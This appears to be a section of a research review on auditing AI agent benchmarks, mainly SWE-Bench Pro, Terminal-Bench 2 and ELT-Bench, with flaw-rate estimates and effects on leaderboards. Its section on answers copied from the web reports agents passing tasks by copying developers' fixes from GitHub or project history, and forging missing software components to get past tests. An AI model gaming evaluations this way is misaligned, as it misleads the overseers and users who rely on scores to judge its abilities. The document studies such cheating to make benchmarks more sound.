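### Does evidence from agents' attempts help?

On ScienceAgentBench, adding agents' programs to the request increased the number of exact matches with known flaws for four of BenchGuard's five models. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 each went from seven to ten, Opus 4.6 from ten to eleven, and Gemini 3.0 Flash from seven to eight. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at seven. The number of findings on the flawed tasks rose by about a third, and the share that at least partly matched a known flaw rose for every model.

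The results on BIXBench were mixed. There the models saw only summaries of what agents had done:

| Auditing model | Exact matches without summaries | Exact matches with summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 11 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 8 |
| All five pooled | 20 | 21 |

Tu and colleagues conclude that summaries are less useful than complete programs, which is plausible. But with the summaries, Flash found five more flaws and Opus 4.6 found five fewer. It is hard to see why the same summaries would help one model so much and harm another, so some of these changes may be variation between runs. The pool's results were much more stable, which is a better argument for using several models than its lead on any one test. Its one additional match was the KEGG question, where a summary showed which method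 an agent had chosen.

For ABA, Wang and colleagues had people review samples of findings from both modes:

| Sample | Findings | Fully confirmed | 95% interval | At least partly confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major flaws, static mode, 12 benchmarks | 56 | 73% | 60–83% | 91% |
| Minor flaws, static mode, 12 benchmarks | 30 | 63% | 46–78% | 83% |
| Major flaws, trajectory mode, SWE-bench Verified | 25 | 92% | 75–98% | 96% |

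Trajectories may well make findings more reliable, but this comparison doesn't isolate their effect. The trajectory sample comes from a single benchmark with well-understood flaws, while the static samples range from mathematics to office work. A fair comparison would review findings from both modes on the same tasks. The review was also internal, so reviewers outside the project might have confirmed fewer findings.

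In another small sample from Terminal-Bench 2, ABA reported 11 flaws in seven tasks that it judged seriously flawed but the maintainers had not repaired. Reviewers fully confirmed eight and partly confirmed one. One confirmed flaw was a speed requirement so tight that the result depended on microseconds. The reviewers rejected a complaint about how a task defined the start and end frames of a jump in a video. These results suggest that the maintainers' list was incomplete and that ABA's precision of 58%, measured against that list, is an underestimate.

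The evidence for using trajectories is stronger for recall. In static mode, ABA reported major flaws in only 5 of the 89 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks, while the maintainers fixed real flaws in 18, so ABA gave a major rating to at most 5 of those 18. It reported minor flaws in another 19 tasks, so it may have detected more of the problems but rated them too low.

On SWE-bench Verified, static mode reported major flaws in 21 of the 500 tasks, but OpenAI's reviewers considered 82 to be seriously flawed. Even if all 21 were among the 82, static mode would have found only 26% of them. Adding the 36 tasks with minor flaws raises the maximum to 70%. If the true number of flawed tasks is closer to the 25 to 50 that Brand and Denain estimated, static mode could have done considerably better. The two sets of human reviewers disagree too much to establish static mode's recall.

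### What the figure of 25.7% is worth

ABA's best-known result comes from Wang and colleagues' static-mode run on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported at least one major flaw in 8,819 tasks (25.7%) and only minor flaws in another 15.1%.

| Field | Tasks audited | Share with a reported major flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 3,900 | 42.2% |
| Medicine | 4,014 | 41.5% |
| Professional work | 1,160 | 38.4% |
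| Science | 3,233 | 25.7% |
| Images and other media | 8,330 | 24.7% |
| Agents and tool use | 3,337 | 20.6% |
| Retrieval | 2,210 | 17.1% |
| Coding | 5,041 | 14.1% |
| Mathematics | 3,060 | 13.2% |

The overall figure is too high for agentic benchmarks, even as a measure of what ABA reported. The combined rate for agents and coding, the two most relevant fields, is 16.7%. The overall figure depends on the mix of benchmarks, and Wang and colleagues audited only a sample of the tasks in many large ones.

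If precision and recall were known, one could estimate the true share of flawed tasks $\pi$ from the flagged share *q*:

$$\pi = \frac{q \times \text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

With a precision of 73%, about 19% of all tasks would be both flagged and flawed. If recall were within the 45% to 83% interval from Terminal-Bench 2, the true share of flawed tasks would be between 23% and 42%, so the headline figure could be roughly right or much too low.

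Neither input is reliable, however. The recall comes from trajectory mode, and static mode probably finds fewer flaws, which would raise the estimate. The precision is a share of findings, while the 25.7% is a share of tasks. A flagged task has 1.6 major findings on average, so its chance of having at least one real flaw is somewhat above 73%, unless the findings are all wrong for the same reason.

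The more serious problem is that the reviewers checked findings only on well-known benchmarks. Their sample of 12 included no medical or safety benchmarks, although those two fields account for 3,310 of the 8,819 flagged tasks. Eleven of the 12 appear in the survey's list of benchmarks, and ABA flagged only 14% of the tasks in those eleven. There is no evidence that its precision of 73% holds on benchmarks where it flags three times that share.

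ABA's results for some benchmarks also look suspicious. It reported major flaws in 115 of 116 tasks in PrefCleanBench, 197 of 200 in BenchmarkCards and 195 of 200 in ClinBench. These rates could come from a fault that affects every task, such as a broken grader, or from a single error by ABA's first agent, which prepares the records for the whole benchmark. Checking a few tasks from each of these benchmarks would show which explanation is right and remove more uncertainty than reviewing another sample from SWE-bench Verified.

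The survey is therefore more useful for deciding which benchmarks people should check first than for estimating how many tasks are broken. The rates vary so much between benchmarks that even a rough auditor can probably identify some of the worst ones. A low rate is weaker evidence that a benchmark is sound, as the results on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 show.

### Newer models

BenchGuard and ABA used models released by April 2026, and later models may have better recall. Dan and colleagues audited SWE-Bench Pro using attempts by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and engineers later worked through the same benchmark.

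An auditor with high recall can still raise many false alarms. In Liu and Yang's study of medical prediction models, GPT-6 Astra found 96% of the planted flaws but also reported problems in 21 of 24 runs on sound models. The tests of BenchGuard and ABA measured precision on flawed tasks or on samples of findings, so they provide no false-alarm rate to compare with this result.

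## SWE-Bench Pro: the same tasks audited by AI systems and by engineers

Several teams have audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, each with a different mixture of AI systems and people, which allows a rare comparison of auditors on the same tasks. Deng and colleagues write that a professional engineer had already reviewed each task, clarified its description, removed ambiguous tests and confirmed that the problem could be solved.

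OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro on 23 February 2026 as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. A day later, the independent researcher who had audited Terminal-Bench 2 with Claude Opus 4.5 published a similar audit of 100 random SWE-Bench Pro tasks and urged people not to switch. In many of the tasks, the tests barely checked the requested feature. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, asks for registration with an invitation token and no email address, but both tests supply one.

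In a flipt task, a solution must reproduce a bug to pass the tests. The developers had written an operator called IsNotOneOf that behaved exactly like IsOneOf. They fixed it later, but the benchmark uses the tests from before the fix. One test applies IsNotOneOf to 3 and a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4, and passes only if the result is "false", although 3 is not in the list.

Another individual audited the whole public set and judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, either because they are ambiguous or because their tests require the exact names the original developers chose. The auditor reported this to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply.

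### OpenAI's audit of July 2026

The best models' pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

An automated filter checked each task's instruction, tests and attempts by models, and flagged 286 tasks. Those tasks then went through two separate reviews.

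In one review, AI agents built on OpenAI's Codex investigated each task in its own environment, where they could run the tests and check whether the surrounding code clarified what the instruction left unspecified. After the agents made several independent passes, a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. The review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each task. They first judged it from the instruction, the tests and the reference solution, before looking at the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. In one task that the audit exposed, from the book catalogue OpenLibrary, the instruction specifies a single space but the hidden test requires two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

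The Decoder also writes that the engineers and the agents agreed in 74% of cases. But that figure concerns the categories of flaw that the agents had chosen, and reviewers who disagree about the flaw can still agree that the task is broken. From the totals, at least 200 + 249 − 286 = 163 tasks must appear on both lists, and at most 200 can. Counting any tasks on neither list as agreement too, the two reviews reached the same verdict on between 57% and 83% of the 286 tasks.

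The engineers and the agents differed most about weak tests. Weak tests were the problem the engineers named most often in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, against 4.1% for the agents. That difference of about 39 tasks may account for most of the gap between the agents' total of 200 and the engineers' 249. The agents may have missed weak tests because they studied how models commonly failed each task, and weak tests let wrong solutions pass.

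The engineers' higher count may be wrong. They saw only tasks that the filter had already flagged, and they eventually read the filter's reasons. Both could have made them more likely to call a task broken. Including a few dozen sound tasks would have shown how often they made that mistake. It is also unclear how the broken tasks were counted. OpenAI reports that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task, yet it counts only 249 of the 286 as broken. Perhaps it required a minimum severity. If the most common label decided, the share of broken tasks would be 39%.

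The published account describes human review of the flagged tasks only, so the audit measured the filter's precision and left its recall unknown. By the engineers' count, 87% of the filter's flags were correct. If a share *m* of the 445 unflagged tasks is also broken, the total share is

$$\frac{249 + 445m}{731}$$

which is 34% if the filter missed nothing and 40% if *m* is 10%. A modest sample would have narrowed this down. If the engineers had also reviewed 60 random unflagged tasks and found six of them broken, the 95% interval for *m* would run from about 5% to 20%, or roughly 20 to 90 missed tasks.

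### The AI audits behind SWE-Bench Pro V2

Scale AI and Reflection AI released SWE-Bench Pro V2 in autumn 2026, after three rounds of repairs and a final review. The first round fixed 40 containers. In the second, an automated audit checked each task's difficulty, whether its tests matched its instruction, and whether it allowed cheating. The audit flagged 387 tasks, found 326 clean and failed to complete on 18. Engineers revised the flagged tasks and ran the audit again until about 700 tasks passed.

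A high pass rate on an audit is weak evidence of task quality when people have revised the tasks until they passed. In the third round, Dan and colleagues ran two new AI audits, which together flagged 200 tasks. Only about 30 tasks had still been failing the earlier audit, so at least 170 or so of the 200 had passed it, if the new audits ran on the revised tasks, as the order of the rounds implies.

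The first new audit, the artifact audit, compared each task's instruction with the list of graded tests and the reference solution, without running anything. It looked for six patterns, including requirements missing from the instruction, contradictions, leaked solutions and changes that no test covers. A human auditor looked over the results. The audit flagged 161 tasks.

For the failure audit, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 each attempted every task in two scaffolds. A language model then read the trajectory, code and test log of each failed run and judged whether the agent or the task caused the failure. It flagged 54 tasks, including the vuls task with the missing ".app" rule.

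Only 15 tasks appear on both lists. Two unrelated lists of these lengths would share about 12 tasks by chance (161 × 54 / 731), so a flag from one audit barely predicted a flag from the other. This is probably because the artifact audit searched for leaked solutions and weak tests, which help agents pass, while the failure audit could flag a task only if a strong agent had failed it. Either audit alone would have missed a large part of what the engineers later confirmed.

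### What the engineers rejected

The engineers spent about two hours per flagged task. They decided whether each claim held fully, partly or not at all, and had to cite the line of the file that settled it. Another engineer and then the project team also reviewed the high-priority claims.

The engineers upheld the flag at least partly on about 140 of the 200 tasks and rejected it on 45. The published counts don't account for the remaining dozen or so. Of the 45 rejected flags, 26 were claims that the instruction gave away the solution. The engineers upheld that claim on only about 22 tasks, so they rejected it more than half the time, but they upheld roughly six in seven of the other claims.

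The artifact audit treated a long, detailed requirements section as a sign of a leak, because such sections often transcribed the reference solution. But a requirement has to be detailed if a test checks the detail. It takes judgement to decide whether a sentence describes what the program should do or how the developers happened to write it, and the AI auditor and the engineers judged this differently.

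The engineers were stricter than the AI agents in OpenAI's audit and more lenient than the AI systems that audited V2. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the AI systems had different jobs in the two audits. In OpenAI's audit, a filter made a list of possible flaws, and the agents sorted the real ones from the false alarms. In the audit of V2, the AI systems made the list and the engineers sorted it.

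### Blind re-implementation

The engineers could repair flaws by editing the instruction, but they usually removed a task if its tests or environment were at fault. In one task from a collection of web applications, for example, the instruction describes a function that receives an Element object, but the test passes it a Document object. The engineers discarded the task instead of changing the instruction to match the faulty test.

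A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then wrote a solution from each edited instruction alone. The edit went into the release only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

This is the most demanding basic grader check, the one that needs an independent correct solution. It also avoids the curse of knowledge. An engineer given the old vuls instruction would probably have returned "Sample.app" and failed.

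One success is limited evidence, though. If only half of competent engineers would pass from a given instruction, a single blind attempt would still succeed half the time. The check also can't expose weak tests.

It also covered only the edited instructions. By the published counts, roughly 475 of the 642 tasks in V2 have unchanged instructions, and the evidence for these comes from the audits and from agents' success. Blind attempts on a random sample of the 475 would be a good way to find problems that all the audits missed.

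A separate repair, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, used a check that took less work. According to Dan and colleagues, its makers started from problems reported publicly or found by outside audits, revised 102 tasks, and tested the revisions with trial runs by AI models. However, models may pass such trials from memory, which a human engineer is much less likely to do.

### What the final review changed

A final review before the release covered every task, including those that neither audit had flagged. Dan and colleagues don't say who carried it out. It changed 340 tasks: the instruction in 116, the tests in one, and the grading files, such as the scripts that run the tests, in 223.

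The instruction edits are the most relevant to the AI audits. V2 repairs 119 unstated requirements. Only 25 of these repairs came from flags the engineers had confirmed, and the final review added the other 94. The paper's totals imply that 17 of the 340 tasks were already on the flagged list, so at least 77 of the 94 repairs were in tasks that neither audit had flagged for any reason.

This looks like poor recall. Counting the 22 discarded tasks as well, the audits had led to 47 confirmed cases of an unstated requirement. The share they found would then be

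$$\frac{47}{47 + 94} \approx 33\%$$

even though missing requirements were one of the patterns that the artifact audit was looking for.

But some of the 94 additions may not repair real flaws. Most are short details, such as an exact value, a string, an ordering or a function's signature. Adding one takes little effort, so a cautious reviewer will do it even if a competent developer could have inferred the detail. The same review reworded or expanded another 15 instructions without fixing any defect. Four agent configurations had also attempted every task, so the failure audit had a good chance of finding any unstated requirement that blocked them. In many of the 77 tasks, the agents must therefore have met the requirement anyway, or the judging model must have attributed the failure to the agent. This doesn't show that the tasks were fair, because an agent can meet an unfair requirement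 by luck or from memory. Running agents on the old and new versions of the 94 tasks would show how many of the additions affect the results.

The 33% figure could also be too high, because the final review was not a complete answer key. Weak tests seem to have received little attention in that review. OpenAI's engineers considered weak tests the main problem in about 69 tasks, while V2 discarded 33 tasks for that reason and repaired one. Unless the two teams had very different standards, dozens of tasks with weak tests may remain in the release.

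Finally, the calculation covers only the third-round audits. The second-round audit flagged more than half of the benchmark and may well have flagged some of the 94 tasks, but the published counts don't show which of the tasks it flagged were later repaired. The recall of the AI audits as a whole is therefore unmeasured. Unflagged tasks still needed review, since the final review found something to change in 323 of the 531, mostly in the grading files.

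### Testing an AI panel on known narrow tests

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) comes closer to a known-flaw check. Aggarwal and Hu asked a panel of two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, whether a task's tests would reject some reasonable correct solution. Each model read only the instruction and the tests, and rated the task from 1 (fine) to 4 (significantly too strict). The panel flagged a task if both models rated it 3 or 4.

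As examples of known flaws, Aggarwal and Hu used the original versions of 75 tasks that SWE-Bench Pro Verified had repaired because of narrow tests. They developed the prompt on 30 of these and kept 45 for the final test. The panel flagged 35 of the 45, a recall of 78% (95% interval 64–87%). On original SWE-bench tasks with narrow tests, its recall was 97%. Aggarwal and Hu attribute the lower recall to SWE-Bench Pro's longer instructions, which state many names and messages, so more of what the tests check appears to be specified.

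The 75 flaws had already attracted public complaints or an outside audit, so they are probably easier to notice than most. It is also unknown how often the panel flags sound SWE-Bench Pro tasks, because Aggarwal and Hu found no tasks they could confidently call sound. On SWE-bench Verified, the panel flagged 4% of sound tasks, but nearly every leading agent had passed those tasks.

That missing rate matters a great deal. The panel flagged 258 of the 731 tasks (35%) for strict tests alone. With a recall of 78% and a false-flag rate of 4%, the estimated share of tasks with such tests is

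$$\frac{0.353 - 0.04}{0.78 - 0.04} \approx 42\%$$

With a false-flag rate of 18%, which is what GPT-6.1 Sol had on its own on SWE-bench Verified, the estimate falls to 29%.

### Answers copied from the web

Several teams auditing the tasks found that agents were passing many of them by looking up the answer. SWE-Bench Pro draws on public projects, so the developers' solution to each task is on the web. The original containers also held each project's history, including the commit (saved change) that solved the task.

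In the second round of repairs to V2, a leading model copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of these tasks, or about two thirds. Copying therefore raised its score by up to 16 percentage points, though some of the 114 lost passes may be due to ordinary variation between runs.

An audit from June 2026 reached a similar conclusion. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, built an agent to read Claude Opus 4.8's trajectories on all 731 tasks. The agent saw the instruction and the trajectory but not the result, and decided whether the model had retrieved the known fix. It judged that the model had done so in 63% of successful runs. Across all runs, the model found the fix on the web in 57% and in the project's history in 9%.

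Cursor then removed the history, restricted the network and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The auditor had judged that Opus 4.8 looked up the answer on about 400 tasks, 63% of its successes, but the model solved only about 100 fewer tasks in the second run. It apparently could have solved about three quarters of those 400 tasks without looking up the answer. Cursor reports no human check of the auditor's verdicts, so the drop in scores, which doesn't depend on them, is the stronger evidence.

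The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point in Cursor's test, but the start-up Datacurve found that about 25% of the model's passes in its own audit sample used the answer from the project's history, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. These findings can both be true if the model could have solved nearly all of those tasks without copying. The amount of copying also varies with the set-up. Jain found that models tried to copy more often when told to keep working without stopping.

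The simplest repair is to remove the history and block the sites that host code. The Center for AI Safety did this in its own copy of the benchmark, but warns in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that stronger models may find other routes. SWE-Bench Pro Verified also blocks a list of sites. With those sites blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures and only 15 of its failures became passes, so chance can explain only a small part of the loss.

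V2 goes further and lets the agent's container contact only the language model. This led some agents to cheat in a new way. When they couldn't download a software component that the task needed, they forged one and stored it outside the code they were submitting. Their solutions passed in the agent's own container. Dan and colleagues therefore grade each agent's changes in a fresh container, where the forged components don't exist and these solutions fail.

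### Scores on V2

Under these conditions, the eleven systems that Dan and colleagues tested solved most of the 642 tasks. The Hard split consists of 51 tasks that models had often failed.

| Model | All 642 tasks | Hard split |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 84.3% |
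| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.2% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.4% | 86.3% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 56.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 52.9% |

Opus 5 failed only four of the 642 tasks, and every task was solved by at least one system. This is good evidence that the repaired benchmark contains few or no impossible tasks. The scores can't show whether the tests accept wrong solutions, because weak tests would also raise them. Some systems may also have passed tasks by recalling the solutions, which were all public before the models' release.

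### Why the estimates run from 15% to 66%

The audits of these 731 tasks arrived at very different shares of flawed tasks:

| Audit | Share | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| Individual audit of the whole set | 15–24% | The task is unsolvable |
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | 27.4% | The task is broken in any of four ways |
| OpenAI, engineers | 34.1% | The same |
| Aggarwal and Hu | 35% | Two models agree that the tests reject some reasonable solution |
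| Dan and colleagues, second-round audit | 53% | An AI auditor reported a problem |
| Dan and colleagues, all rounds | 66% | The task left the benchmark, or one of its own files changed |

Much of the spread comes from differing definitions. The 66% covers 480 tasks, but 223 of these had changes only to their grading files, often because the script ran a whole project's tests instead of the relevant ones. These changes prevented some crashes and timeouts, but correcting the same scripting flaw in many tasks adds a great deal to the total. Without the 223 tasks, the share is 35%, close to the figure from OpenAI's engineers.

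The individual audit, at the low end, counted only tasks that can't be solved, so it left out weak tests. Subtracting the tasks whose main problem was weak tests lowers OpenAI's figures to 23.3% for the agents and 24.7% for the engineers. The comparable figure for V2 is 24.6%, made up of 141 tasks with unstated requirements, 15 with contradictions, and 24 with faults in the environment or test lists that took more than a change to the grading files to fix.

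So three audits suggest that about a quarter of the original tasks could reject correct work. Their agreement may be partly coincidence, because the V2 figure includes the 94 additions whose importance is uncertain, and audits can reach similar totals by flagging different tasks.

The share of tasks counted as flawed depends on the threshold as much as on the definition. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 258 tasks (35% of the benchmark), but only 115 (16%) got the highest rating from both models. The tests for the other 143 accept only one of several valid choices, such as one wording of an error message. The models were instructed to flag such a task even if most developers would make the choice that the tests accept. The audit therefore supports either figure, depending on whether a requirement that most people would guess correctly counts as a flaw.

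The count also depends on the remedy. Reviewers add a sentence to an instruction even in doubtful cases because it takes little effort, but they need a better reason to discard a task because that makes the benchmark smaller. V2 lost only 89 tasks, or 12%.

Datacurve's widely quoted error rate of about a third is a share of attempts rather than tasks, so a few badly broken tasks could account for many of the errors. Datacurve drew a small sample of 30 random tasks, had ten model configurations attempt each one three times, and asked a language model whether each attempt was correct. VentureBeat reports that SWE-Bench Pro's graders wrongly passed 8.5% of the attempts and wrongly failed 24%. Datacurve was also promoting its own benchmark, DeepSWE, for which the same method gave error rates of 0.3% and 1.1%. Yet in the audit by Zhang and colleagues, DeepSWE's graders accepted reference solutions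 with a block missing on about a third of the tasks. A grader may therefore make few errors on agents' actual attempts and still leave much of a task unchecked.

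## What removing flawed tasks does to scores and rankings

Suppose a share $b$ of a benchmark's tasks is flawed, and an agent passes a share $p$ of the sound tasks and a share $q$ of the flawed ones. Its score is

$$S = (1-b)\,p + b\,q$$

If a fraction $b$ of a benchmark's tasks are flawed, an agent that passes a fraction $p$ of the sound tasks and $q$ of the flawed ones scores $(1-b)p + bq$. Removing the flawed tasks changes the score to $p$, a gain of $b(p-q)$. The gain is large if many tasks are flawed and the agent fails them much more often than the sound ones. If weak tests make the flawed tasks easier than the sound ones, the score falls.

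OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken, yet the best model passed 80.3% of the benchmark. Even if that model passed every sound task, these would contribute only 70 points, and the other 10.3 must come from broken tasks:

$$q \ge \frac{0.803 - 0.70}{0.30} \approx 34\%$$

If the model passed 90% of the sound tasks, it must have passed about 58% of the broken ones. So a task can count as broken even if some agents pass it.

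Weak tests explain part of this, but OpenAI's engineers named them as the main problem in only 9.4% of the tasks, and named other flaws in 24.7%. Even a model that passed every sound task and every task with weak tests would have to pass about a fifth of the tasks with other flaws to reach 80.3%. The model that scored 80.3% may have guessed the missing requirements, remembered them from training, or copied the developers' solution from the web. The engineers may also have been too strict and marked some sound tasks as flawed.

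### Why flaws matter more as agents improve

If agents always fail the flawed tasks, the share of an agent's failures that comes from flaws is

$$\frac{b}{b + (1-b)(1-p)}$$

With 10% of tasks flawed, this gives:

| Pass rate on sound tasks | Score | Points lost to flaws | Share of failures due to flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27% | 3 | 14% |
| 60% | 54% | 6 | 22% |
| 90% | 81% | 9 | 53% |
| 99% | 89% | 10 | 92% |

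The benchmark is the same in every row, but stronger agents make fewer mistakes of their own, so benchmark flaws cause a larger share of their failures. An audit of a strong model's failures will therefore find a high rate of flaws even if the benchmark has fairly few overall.

Stronger agents also expose flaws that weaker ones never reach. An agent that can't get the vuls scanner to list any applications will fail whether or not the instruction mentions the ".app" ending. Dan and colleagues credit Nadgir et al. with the argument that flaws often surface only once agents are strong enough, so a benchmark needs maintenance even after the top scores have levelled off. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports 15 errors in tasks and 20 tasks with shortcuts, found by reading agents' logs on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce the results of published papers. The researchers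 think these flaws would have been hard to find earlier. Some flaws can be found without a strong agent, though, as when a do-nothing agent exposed the flaw in tau-bench's refusal tasks.

### The repair of Terminal-Bench 2.0

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou et al., 2026) describes how Terminal-Bench's maintainers repaired 28 of its 89 tasks and released the result as version 2.1. AI agents gathered users' complaints and old logs, looked for flaws and proposed repairs, and the maintainers decided which repairs to accept. In 16 of the repaired tasks, the instruction did not match the tests. Twelve relied on outside software or web content that had changed since the benchmark's release, and eight had faults in the environment, such as too little memory. Some tasks had more than one problem.

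Wang and colleagues tested Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA) on flaws listed in the maintainers' proposal for these repairs. AI auditors helped find those flaws, so the list probably overrepresents the kinds that AI systems are good at noticing.

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions, and scores rose by up to 12 percentage points. The agents' average pass rate on the 28 tasks rose from 35% before the repair to 48% after it, which added about 4 points to the average score on the whole benchmark. There were only three of the 28 tasks that no agent had passed before the repair, which is further evidence that agents can often pass flawed tasks.

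Five tasks account for most of the change. In two of them, the agent has to write a single file that works as a program in two languages. The tests rejected any attempt that left another file in the same folder, even though the instruction didn't forbid this. After the repair, pass rates rose from 5% to 80% on one task and to 67% on the other.

The pass rate fell on ten tasks, though most of the drops were small enough that chance could explain them. The largest drop, from 53% to 37%, was on a typesetting task. The grader had accepted wrong results because a fault in the environment left it with no correct text to compare the agent's work with.

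The order of the agents hardly changed. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical, was 0.958 (95% interval 0.88–0.98), and no agent moved more than three places. The two weakest agents lost accuracy. Buchanan and colleagues point out that 19 of the 28 tasks were hard, so the repairs made little difference to agents that rarely solve hard tasks.

For some agents, the time limit mattered more than the flaws. More than half of the failed attempts on version 2.1 ran out of time. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's scaffold than in the benchmark's standard one, but most of that gap disappeared when both had up to 32 times as long. A benchmark with no flawed tasks can still give a misleading comparison if one agent is slower.

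### Removing the tasks that an auditor flags

Wang and colleagues tried removal instead. They recalculated public leaderboards without the tasks that ABA had flagged in trajectory mode, and report that average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. The effect on the leading agents depended on whether they removed only tasks with major flaws or also those with minor ones:

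| Benchmark | Flaws removed | Gains in the new top 15 | Largest move in the new top 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Major | 4.1–5.3 points | 4 places |
| SWE-bench Verified | Major and minor | 10.7–13.2 points | 8 places |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Major | 3.1–9.3 points | 5 places |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Major and minor | 5.7–14.8 points | 7 places |

A higher score after removing tasks doesn't show that those tasks were flawed, because removing any tasks that agents tend to fail, including sound but hard ones, also raises scores. The gains from removing tasks with major flaws from SWE-bench Verified are fairly credible, since reviewers confirmed 92% of a sample of the major-flaw findings. The larger gains from also removing tasks with minor flaws are more doubtful. Competent developers can work around minor flaws, and removing these tasks means the benchmark no longer tests whether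 agents can too.

With minor flaws included, an agent built by EPAM fell from 5th to 13th on SWE-bench Verified, while one built by Sonar rose from 15th to 7th. The differences in score were smaller than these eight-place moves suggest. EPAM's agent had led Sonar's by 2 points and now trailed it by 0.5, which is two or three tasks. The agents in places 4 to 15 were all within 0.8 points of each other.

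### Audits that look only at failures

ELT-Bench contains 100 tasks in which agents build pipelines that extract data from various sources, load it into a data warehouse, and transform it into specified tables. The tasks require 203 tables in total, and an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced only 46 of them correctly (22.7%). *ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether the errors came from the agent or the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 examined 660 columns that didn't match the reference answers, and a data engineer reviewed its reports. They attributed 33% of the mismatches to the benchmark. In one column, for example, the agent gave growth rates as decimals, such as 0.0441, while the reference answer used percentages, such as 4.41.

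Zanoli and colleagues corrected the grading script and removed 30 columns with unreliable reference answers, which raised the agent's score to 66 tables (32.5%). The gain was modest even though 67 of the 81 failed tasks they audited (83%) contained at least one benchmark fault, because 55 of those 67 also contained agent mistakes and a table passes only if all its columns are right. They also kept 32 columns with ambiguous descriptions because they want agents to handle ambiguity.

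The audit covered only columns that the grader had rejected, so it could find false fails but not false passes. In a separate check, three engineers looked at 15 columns that the grader had accepted and found no mistakes. With a sample this small, up to 18% of the accepted columns could still be wrong.

An audit that checks only failures can make a score less accurate. Suppose an agent correctly solves 70 of 100 tasks, but the grader rejects six of its correct solutions and accepts six incorrect ones. These errors cancel out, so the reported score of 70% is right. The audit would restore the six rejected solutions but miss the six false passes, raising the score to 76%. Fixing false passes often lowers scores, as it did on CVE-Bench and when SWE-Bench Pro Verified stopped agents from copying solutions.

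Auditing only one agent's failures can also favour that agent, because the auditors correct its false fails but miss those that affect only its competitors. There is no sign of this on ELT-Bench, where a second agent gained 25 tables from the corrections and the audited one gained 20. Auditors could avoid both problems by examining random samples of passes and failures from several agents.

### When rankings change

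Suppose agent 1 is better than agent 2 on the sound tasks, so $p_1 > p_2$. Agent 2 will still rank higher on the full benchmark if

$$q_2 - q_1 > \frac{1-b}{b}\,(p_1 - p_2)$$

If 10% of tasks are flawed, an agent that trails another on the sound tasks can score higher overall only if its lead on the flawed tasks is more than 9 times as large as its deficit on the sound ones. If half the tasks are flawed, its lead only has to be larger than its deficit. If every agent fails every flawed task, those tasks make the gaps between agents look smaller than they should, but they can't change the order.

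Rankings are therefore most likely to change when agents have similar scores, when many tasks are flawed, or when the flaws affect some agents more than others. On ELT-Bench, the two agents were five tables apart before the corrections and tied afterwards, though they passed different tables. The 19 agents on Terminal-Bench had more widely spread scores, which makes a high correlation between the rankings more likely. The correlation is less informative about the order of the few agents at the top, which is what most leaderboard readers care about.

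Benchmarks in which systems turn questions into database queries are a counterexample. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports only a weak correlation between rankings before and after the errors were corrected. Zanoli and colleagues note that more than half of the questions in some of these benchmarks contain errors, so the flawed questions can outweigh the sound ones.

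False passes that come from cheating probably distort rankings more than most false fails do. A missing requirement tends to hold back every agent that doesn't remember the answer, but agents differ widely in how often they cheat. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports that on SWE-Bench Pro, the share of unearned passes ranged from 0% for GPT-6 Astra to 73% for Claude Fable 5. Correcting a ranking for this requires each agent's own error rates, which are rarely available. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) has them only for SWE-bench Verified, and even there relies on a simulation for false fails.

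### Repair or removal

Removing tasks takes less work than repairing them, because anyone with the stored results for each task can recalculate the scores without rerunning the agents. But removal can make the benchmark easier. Suppose the agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 passed 65% of the 61 tasks that needed no repair. Their average score would have been about 55% originally, 60% after the repair, and 65% if the maintainers had removed the 28 flawed tasks instead. The five-point difference between repair and removal would come from dropping tasks that are hard even without their flaws. Removal would also have made the margins of error about a fifth wider.

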